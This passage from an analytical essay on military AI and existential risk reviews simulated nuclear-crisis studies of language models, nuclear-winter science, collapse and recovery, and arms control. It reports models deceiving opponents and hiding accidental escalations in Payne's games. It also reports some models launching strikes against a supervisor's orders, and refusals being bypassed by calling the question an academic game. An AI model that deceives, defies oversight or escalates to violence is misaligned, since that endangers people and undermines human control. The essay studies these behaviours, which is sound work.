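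Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI down. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome would not always lead to war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. The estimates are also one researcher's guesses. Still, they suggest that anyone who relies on MAIM to slow AI down should take the risk of war almost as seriously as the chance of success.

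### When the fear is mistaken

Fearon may be right that AI will not disarm a nuclear power, but leaders act on what they believe. In the early 1980s, the United States was not planning a surprise nuclear attack, but the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was looking for signs of one. It relied partly on a computer program that scored Soviet strength against a fixed American score of 100. Soviet analysts considered 60 the minimum for safety, and by 1984 the score had dropped to about 45, according to an American intelligence review that became public in 2015.

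The Soviet Union did not attack either, despite that score. American missile defences have likewise led Russia to build new weapons rather than to strike. Fearon thinks they helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, although 44 interceptors could never stop a full Russian attack. Even attacks on nuclear forces have not led to nuclear war. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine damaged its bombers. Pakistan did not use them in 2025 either, when India, according to Arms Control Today, attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

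On this record, mistaken fear has led to more weapons much more often than to a first strike. But neither Russia nor Pakistan had reason to think it was about to lose its whole arsenal. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis or the early days of a war. Rendall and colleagues share that worry.

A mistaken fear of being disarmed would be hard to dispel. A navy that could not find its rival's submarines could not safely prove this, because revealing what its sensors can do would help the rival to hide. Overconfidence would be just as dangerous. A government that wrongly believed AI had cut its losses in a first strike from 60 to 20 would attack at the lower threshold, and would discover its error only when the rival retaliated.

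## How language models behave in simulated crises

An official who overestimates the chances of a first strike may be relying on a staff paper written with a language model's help. Nobody has published records of how models advise governments in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers place them in simulated ones and study their choices. Some of the results are alarming, but they depend heavily on each game's rules, which news reports often leave out.

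### The first simulations

In a typical crisis simulation, a researcher tells a language model that it leads or advises a country, describes the situation, and lists the permitted moves, which may range from opening talks to launching nuclear weapons. The model picks a move and explains it. A program then works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt. The researcher runs the simulation many times because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

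Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2024. In each game, copies of one model played eight invented countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, while another model described the results of their actions. The games started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the team ran each of five models ten times from each starting point. They measured escalation by scoring every action on a scale from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28.

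*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated early in the games, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. One of the five, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

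Scores like these count one nuclear attack as much as fifteen acts of posturing, so a country that held many military exercises can have the same average as one that destroyed a city. Ten runs are also too few to catch rare events reliably. If a model launched a nuclear attack in one game out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten games would include no attack.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear option, and compared their choices with those of OpenAI models of the time simulating the same discussions. The models agreed with the experts on many choices, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the models' choices.

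Newer models did not clearly do better. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested twelve later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Some of the twelve launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

### The King's College London games

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

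In each turn, a model first assesses the situation and how far it can believe its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match, and both sides act at the same time. The models choose from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action has a number between −95 and 1,000 that the models cannot see. The side with the higher number gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Otherwise play stops after 40 turns, or at a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in some scenarios. Any nuclear-level move also has a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move learns that the escalation was an accident.

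By Payne's count, 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack on cities. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or higher | Games with a strategic threat or higher | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
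| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure for nuclear use could include games in which a model only threatened cities. Payne counts every action numbered 450 or more as tactical use, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats. The university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same number for games in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

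This figure is also a share of games, each of which contains many choices. The models made about 650 choices in all. Payne lists 28 at 450 or above that came before a game's final turn, and the models can have made at most 42 more in final turns. Such choices were therefore between 4% and 11% of the total.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but a model deliberately chose it only once, when Gemini launched on the fourth turn of a scenario that described an imminent enemy attack. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, criticizes how Payne designed and interpreted that rule.

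The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession, even when they were losing badly. The list of actions included eight concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices.

The models also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time while the stakes were low. Once its moves reached nuclear demonstrations or beyond, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." When an accident made a move more violent than intended, no model told its opponent, though the instructions had suggested considering this. After one accident, Claude wrote that the other side might think it was part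 of a plan. Payne acknowledges that the models' explanations could be rationalisations, as people's can be.

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened, so the effect of the threats is unclear.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight and crossed the tactical threshold in all eight. Near the end of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

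### Studies that found restraint

Six months later, a much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but it also chose not to escalate at all in 58% of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

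The contrast with Payne is smaller than it looks, because a single question gives a model one chance to use a nuclear weapon and a game gives it many. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

Choices within a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model that is restrained in nearly every answer could still be dangerous over a long crisis.

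The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the prompt included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

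Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the effect of changing only the language. Nine models were asked to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. Launching would win immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, in situations where its side was losing badly, level or already winning. The table gives the share of runs in which each of five models launched, first for English and then for Japanese.

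| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The four models that are not in the table launched in most runs, whatever the language. For Claude Sonnet, the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When its side was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese answers often mentioned moral consequences and human lives, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suspects that the difference comes from Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in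 the training data, which he could not inspect.

GPT-5.2 looks like one of the most aggressive models in that table, yet it was the most restrained in Payne's games without deadlines. The most likely explanation is that Touchent asked only about the final round. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of a known ending directly, using 320 very simple games with four models. In each period, each player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best result for a player is attacking a peaceful rival, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Two-player games ended in war 65% of the time when the players did not know how long the game would last, and every time when they knew there would be exactly ten periods.

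Game theorists would expect this. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so both players do better by attacking. Both know this in the ninth period, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Adding a third player raised the share of wars to 81%, while letting two players exchange non-binding public messages cut it to 42.5%.

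A prompt can also encourage restraint. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play six parties to the dispute over Greenland, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt stressed that the United States might use coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its original level.

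### How the rules reward escalation

A model that escalates in these games may simply be playing them well. In Payne's game the more violent move gains territory, so a player that makes concessions loses territory unless its opponent concedes even more. The scenario texts also encourage escalation. In them, allies will defect if the player backs down, or the side that hesitates before a first strike "faces total annihilation". The scoring covers territory and military strength but not deaths. A state that launches an all-out nuclear attack can win outright unless the other side launches one in the same turn.

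The moves a simulation allows can also affect how models behave. Payne's models could withdraw or propose a ceasefire, but they could not choose a trade like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed list by adding "none of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, and all 14 of those arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation. A model that never concedes when it can only fight or give way might offer a bargain if the rules allowed one.

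The rules of a simulation do not fully explain how models behave in it. In English, Claude Opus never launched when its side was level or winning, even though launching was the winning move and the prompt had told it to win. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in Payne's tournament, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Training evidently makes some models reluctant to escalate, sometimes even when they have an incentive to do so.

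Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games, so it is hard to say whether the models are unusually aggressive. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American government war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but those games had different rules. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. It favors concrete cases, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, informed by exercises with people.

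The models may also behave differently because they can tell that they are in a game. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. They cooperated once he described the decision as a move in an academic game. This suggests that the same models would be more cautious about a decision presented as real. However, military planners often use war games, so an officer might well describe a real problem to a model as an exercise and get a less cautious answer.

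### Whether any of this could start a war

There is no evidence that any government lets a language model decide on a nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of that decision. Payne himself says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

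AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will ever let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The technical reasons are that an enemy could manipulate what the system sees, and that there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. The article also argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the most important decision of their lives. It adds that armed forces have little use for such a system, because they mostly choose nuclear targets in advance and AI helps most with moving targets. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions. The article concludes that simulations in which a model commands the missiles distract from the ways AI could lead humans into war, such as arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders only a few minutes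 to respond.

This is a strong objection to treating a simulated launch as a forecast, but a weaker answer to the worry about advice. The article also argues that leaders would not follow an AI against their own judgement, but advice can influence them before they have formed one. The article itself gives some evidence of this when it warns that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas anyone presents. If a language model drafts those first options, its tendencies could affect the decision even though a person makes it.

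Payne, and Jensen and colleagues, both give this as a reason for their research, and models are already reaching the people who write such drafts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT among tools for command staffs, though by 2024 developers had only demonstrated them. Scale AI, which helped to produce the benchmark, has a commercial interest in how armed forces judge such models. The chatbot error about a Chinese ship in 2026 showed that a model's mistake can pass from an analyst to commanders.

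For advisers, the benchmark's results on threats and consistency matter more than the simulated launches. If the models behaved in practice as they did in the test, a staff that replaced ERNIE with GLM would see nuclear options recommended almost three times as often. An analyst who asked only once would not know that the same model might recommend something quite different if asked again. None of these studies measured whether such advice changes what officials decide, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future work.

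## Whether a nuclear war would end in collapse or extinction

If bad advice, a false alarm or a planned attack did start a nuclear war, the last two steps of the argument would depend on what the war did to the rest of the world. People often confuse three questions: how many people would die, whether civilisation would collapse, and whether the survivors would recover. A very high death toll need not mean that civilisation would collapse or that the survivors would fail to recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but most European kingdoms survived it. A war that killed 99% of the people alive today would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as lived on Earth 3,000 years ago.

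### Deaths from the explosions

The earliest estimates come from American war plans. Maas and colleagues report that a 1955 plan would have killed 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the whole American arsenal, would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Daniel Ellsberg later described projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide from an American first strike, nearly one in five of the people then alive, because fallout would also have killed people in neutral and friendly countries. These figures left out Soviet retaliation. Ellsberg says they also left out deaths by fire, which the planners considered too hard to predict.

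The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction. The United States and Russia held nearly nine in ten of the remaining warheads. Most weapons are also less powerful than they were in 1962, when the American plan called for nearly 8,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT).

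A war with fewer and smaller weapons than the 1962 plan called for could kill more people. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published a scenario in which 4,400 weapons with a combined power of 440 megatons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The explosions kill 360 million people, more than the 1962 plan would have, because every weapon is aimed at a city and cities have grown. In a 2019 simulation by Princeton researchers, the United States and Russia attacked each other's forces first and then each other's largest cities, and 34 million people died within hours. The two death tolls differ tenfold largely because the assumed targets differ. Even the higher toll is less than 5% of today's world population.

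### From burning cities to failed harvests

Estimates that reach billions of deaths do so because they include famine. In 1983 a group of scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed that a large nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings over a wide area, and many small fires can merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the usual conditions for a firestorm, which come from cities that burned in the Second World War. Half the buildings in an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres must be on fire at once, the wind must be light, and the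 area must contain at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre.

Fuel that burns with too little oxygen gives off soot, which stays in the air longer the higher it goes. Rain washes soot out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. Almost no rain falls in the stratosphere above, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. Soot can also rise further because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from wildfires in British Columbia in August 2017 started at about 12 kilometres and reached 23 kilometres within two months, according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado.

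Soot in the stratosphere darkens and cools the ground. The climate scientist Joshua Coupe simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 teragrams (150 million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere. He told Eos, a science magazine, that global temperatures fell to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. The last ice age was about 5°C colder than today. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface dropped by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%. Crops would fail in much of the northern hemisphere because the growing season would be too short, too dark and too dry.

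### The famine estimates

Xia and colleagues used simulations of the weather after a nuclear war to model crops and fisheries, and to estimate how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. They assumed that stored food had run out by then, countries had stopped trading food, and half the grain normally fed to animals went to people. In their calculation, each person who was fed received 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else received nothing.

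| War | Weapons | Soot | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
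| United States and Russia, with attacks on other countries | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

News reports usually give the results as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Both figures are for large wars. India and Pakistan together had about 350 warheads in 2025, and neither is known to have tested a weapon as powerful as 100 kilotons. If 250 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb were used, the estimated number of people without food would be below a billion.

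The American and Russian case also looks high. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, the committee criticises earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals. It thinks they would more likely fire about half, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. It also asks modellers to use a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, whereas Xia and colleagues assumed that all 4,400 warheads would be aimed at cities.

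The end of trade causes many of the deaths in the smaller wars. By the same method, stopping food trade in 2010 without any war would have left about 5% of people, or some 350 million, unfed. The figure for the smallest war is lower only because people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. If governments shared all food equally, stopped feeding crops to animals and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. The death toll after a regional war would therefore depend heavily on whether exporting countries kept selling food, which climate models cannot predict. With 150 Tg, crop production would fall by about 90%, and sharing could not prevent mass starvation.

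Xia and colleagues left out some ways people might adapt, such as growing hardier crops, farming seaweed or making sugar from wood. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) describes balanced diets that such foods could supply after 150 Tg of soot, but leaves open how much industry, energy and trade would remain to produce them. Other omissions make the famine model's estimates of deaths too low. It leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, which would increase as the heated soot destroyed ozone.

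### The dispute over soot

The strongest scientific challenge to nuclear winter concerns how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory studied the smallest war in the table, with fifty 15-kiloton weapons on each side, and found no nuclear winter (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). Earlier researchers, including Michael Mills and Alan Robock, had estimated the soot at 5 Tg and placed it directly into their climate model, between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up. Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires themselves. Their fires made about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months.

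Both groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues put 5 Tg of soot at the altitude Mills had chosen, they got cooling similar to his. The disagreement is therefore about how cities burn rather than how the climate responds.

Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had not simulated a city likely to burn fiercely. Hess explains that the laboratory was reluctant to target a foreign city in its simulation, so it used a generic suburb of Atlanta. Robock's group calculated that the target area contained only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, about a thirtieth of what a firestorm needs. They also objected that the simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, while Hiroshima burned for hours, and that the simulated air was dry. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which pushes smoke higher.

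In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers ran new simulations with more fuel. They agreed that their original fire had not been a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete and would collapse into smouldering rubble. They defended the short simulation by arguing that soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They conceded that the role of moisture needed more research. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, later found that without moisture even extreme fires do not send smoke high enough to alter the climate. Moist air can also produce rain that washes soot out, so adding moisture to the model would not necessarily favour Robock's position.

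A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, tested how the amount of fuel changes the climate effects. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found no global effect when fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. When a hundred simultaneous firestorms burned 16 grams per square centimetre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

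The only nuclear firestorm on record, at Hiroshima, offers a little direct evidence of how high the smoke rises. David Romps and colleagues calculated a minimum height from a note by the navigator of the plane that bombed the city (Starr 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*). He wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 kilometres away. A military memorandum said that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had limited the crew's view. The top of the smoke must therefore still have been above the horizon, which meant it was at least 11.3 kilometres high. This supports the altitude that Mills chose, but it does not show how much soot reached that height, and Hiroshima was largely a wooden city.

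Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests explain part of this split, since a nuclear winter that also starved the attacker would make a first strike pointless. The Livermore results fit this pattern poorly, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found that cooling was possible if enough fuel burned.

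The studies from the weapons laboratories all concern a small war in South Asia, so they are weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia. If the sceptics' objections reduced the estimated soot from a US-Russian war by nine-tenths, about 15 Tg would remain, close to the amount that leaves more than 900 million people without food in the second row of the table. The objections would have to reduce the estimate even further to rule out a global famine.

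The National Academies committee did not take a side. It did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. Ross reports that it found broad agreement that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but too much uncertainty about how much soot would get there and what would follow. The committee considered the fires and the human response to be the least understood parts of the chain of events, and asked researchers to run different models on the same scenarios. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, no federal agency has set up a research programme.

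The United Nations last assessed the effects of nuclear war in 1988. It has appointed a new scientific panel, whose report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. In April 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the 1988 study does not cover how the effects of even a limited war could spread through a closely connected world economy (Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*).

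### Whether civilisation would collapse

A famine on the scale of the 150 Tg scenario would almost certainly bring down most states. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive two years, and it is hard to see how a government could keep collecting taxes or running a power grid. No model shows that states would collapse, but the judgement is fairly safe.

Smaller wars are harder to judge, because there are arguments both for and against collapse and neither comes with a probability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures far from the explosions, because food, water, energy, trade and finance depend on one another and companies have built them for efficiency instead of resilience. For example, a port that loses power cannot unload grain, and a government that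 cannot import grain may lose control of its cities. But governments have rationed food and directed industry through very destructive wars, as Britain and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, although both had allies who could supply them.

Luke Kemp, the CSER researcher who studies past collapses, gives reasons to think a modern collapse could be worse than earlier ones. In his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that the fall of an ancient state was often no disaster for ordinary people, who escaped its taxes and went on farming. People in parts of the former Roman Empire grew taller. But most people today cannot grow their own food, and no earlier state had nuclear weapons to use as it fell. Kemp has compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb, so that a fall does more harm the higher they are. Past collapses were also regional, so survivors could trade with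 neighbouring areas or move there.

Some regions might escape the worst effects. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could still feed its people after 150 Tg of soot, mainly because its wheat would hold up, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both would have to manage without imported fuel, medicines and machine parts, and refugees would probably arrive. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) looks for the mix of hardy crops that would feed New Zealand's population after all trade had ended. This would work only if farmers had the seed and fuel to change what they plant in time. If two or three countries kept working governments, universities and factories, recovery could start there even if the rest of the world collapsed.

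### Whether anyone would survive

Under even the worst famine estimate, more than a billion people survive. Toon's lecture notice compares nuclear war with the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, and puts possible deaths close to the world's population. But it also describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme, and humans can fish, store food and heat shelters. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

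In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the population. The last is far more than any of these models predict and would leave about 800,000 people. She judged that humanity would probably survive even that, because the survivors would be scattered across many places and few enough to live for some time on the food left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm.

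The scattering matters because every group has to fail for humanity to die out. If there were 1,000 separate groups and each had only a 1% chance of lasting, the chance that all of them would fail is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

This assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A winter that ruined harvests everywhere for ten years would threaten them all at once, so the true risk would be higher. Nobody has observed people trying to survive such a winter, so how much higher is a matter of judgement. The case for survival still looks strong, because some groups would live on warmer coasts or near large stores of food.

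### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Survivors would have books, tools, domesticated plants and animals, and ruined cities full of refined metal to rebuild with. Trams ran again in part of Hiroshima three days after the bomb, but the city had help from the rest of Japan, and no outside help would be available after a worldwide collapse. Earlier history is also fairly encouraging, because people invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, and cities and states followed in most of them. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so there is less reason to be sure that it would happen again, though survivors would know that it was possible.

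Haydn Belfield's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* is about the period after a nuclear war that humanity survives. Maas and colleagues describe two ways such a war could still do permanent damage. The survivors might decline slowly towards extinction, or they might rebuild a society with much worse prospects than the present one.

A shortage of resources could cause a slow decline. Early industry ran on coal that lay close to the surface, and miners have already taken much of it. The philosopher William MacAskill considers this a serious obstacle to a second industrial revolution and a reason to leave easily reached coal in the ground. But large surface deposits remain, and there are substitutes. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal, and rivers can drive mills and generators. These sources could probably support some industry, but it is unclear whether they could support enough for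 a full recovery.

More wars could interrupt a recovery. A war that used 2,000 warheads would leave thousands of others, and desperate governments might fight over farmland. The danger from old weapons would shrink, because most modern warheads contain tritium, a gas that only an advanced industry can replace and half of which decays in about twelve years. Wars could prevent recovery permanently only if they recurred in an endless cycle, which Bostrom finds hard to explain.

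Worse institutions may be the most plausible lasting harm from a nuclear war. The governments most likely to survive a famine might be those most willing to seize food and shoot looters, and their successors might inherit those habits. This would count as existential only if bad government lasted indefinitely. Kemp calculated that ancient civilisations lasted an average of 336 years. Anyone who expects a post-war tyranny to be permanent therefore has to explain why it would last so much longer, for example by pointing to surveillance technology that no ancient ruler had.

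## Whether rivals can agree to limit military AI

The case that military rivalry raises existential risk is strongest if nobody can stop the rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while they were still enemies, yet many people who write about an AI arms race assume that it can't be stopped. Whether states could limit military AI depends on which use they want to limit. An agreement on whether AI may launch nuclear weapons looks much easier to reach than one on drones or intelligence software.

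### Reasons for pessimism

AI is harder to limit than most weapons because so many of its uses are civilian. Software that finds crops in satellite images can be adapted to find tanks, and no government will give up the agricultural use to deny its rivals the military one. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible, but they think states may be able to limit particular uses.

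Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, cite further differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but the leading AI developers are private companies, which may give less weight to national interests. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first American–Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles took two and a half years to negotiate. In 2026, AI models went from first beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one in about eight months.

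Each side also fears being cheated. A state that kept an agreement while its rival secretly broke it might end up worse off than with no agreement, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the fear is reasonable. Inspections are the usual safeguard, but they can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. According to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026), American and Chinese officials both worry that restraint would help the other side.

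However, an agreement can hold even if cheats are not certain to be caught. Suppose a government would gain G from a violation that nobody noticed, and lose L if its rival found out and responded. If d is the chance of detection, cheating pays only when:

(1 − d)G > dL, so d < G/(G + L)

Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. Any chance of detection above one in three is then enough to deter it. If the weapon is nearly useless, so that the gain is only 1 and the loss is still 20, a 5% chance is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why states can ban a weapon of little military value with hardly any inspection, while a ban on a very useful one needs a lot.

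### Lessons from nuclear history

Matthijs Maas, who later led the work on the CSER chapter, thinks arms control for military AI may be more feasible than it looks. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he draws three lessons from nuclear weapons.

One reason to think rivals could agree to limit military AI is that norms can slow or reverse the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. But the United States also limited the spread by promising to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and by putting heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes.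 The treaty's heaviest obligations also fell on states without nuclear weapons, while the rivalry over military AI is mainly between great powers.

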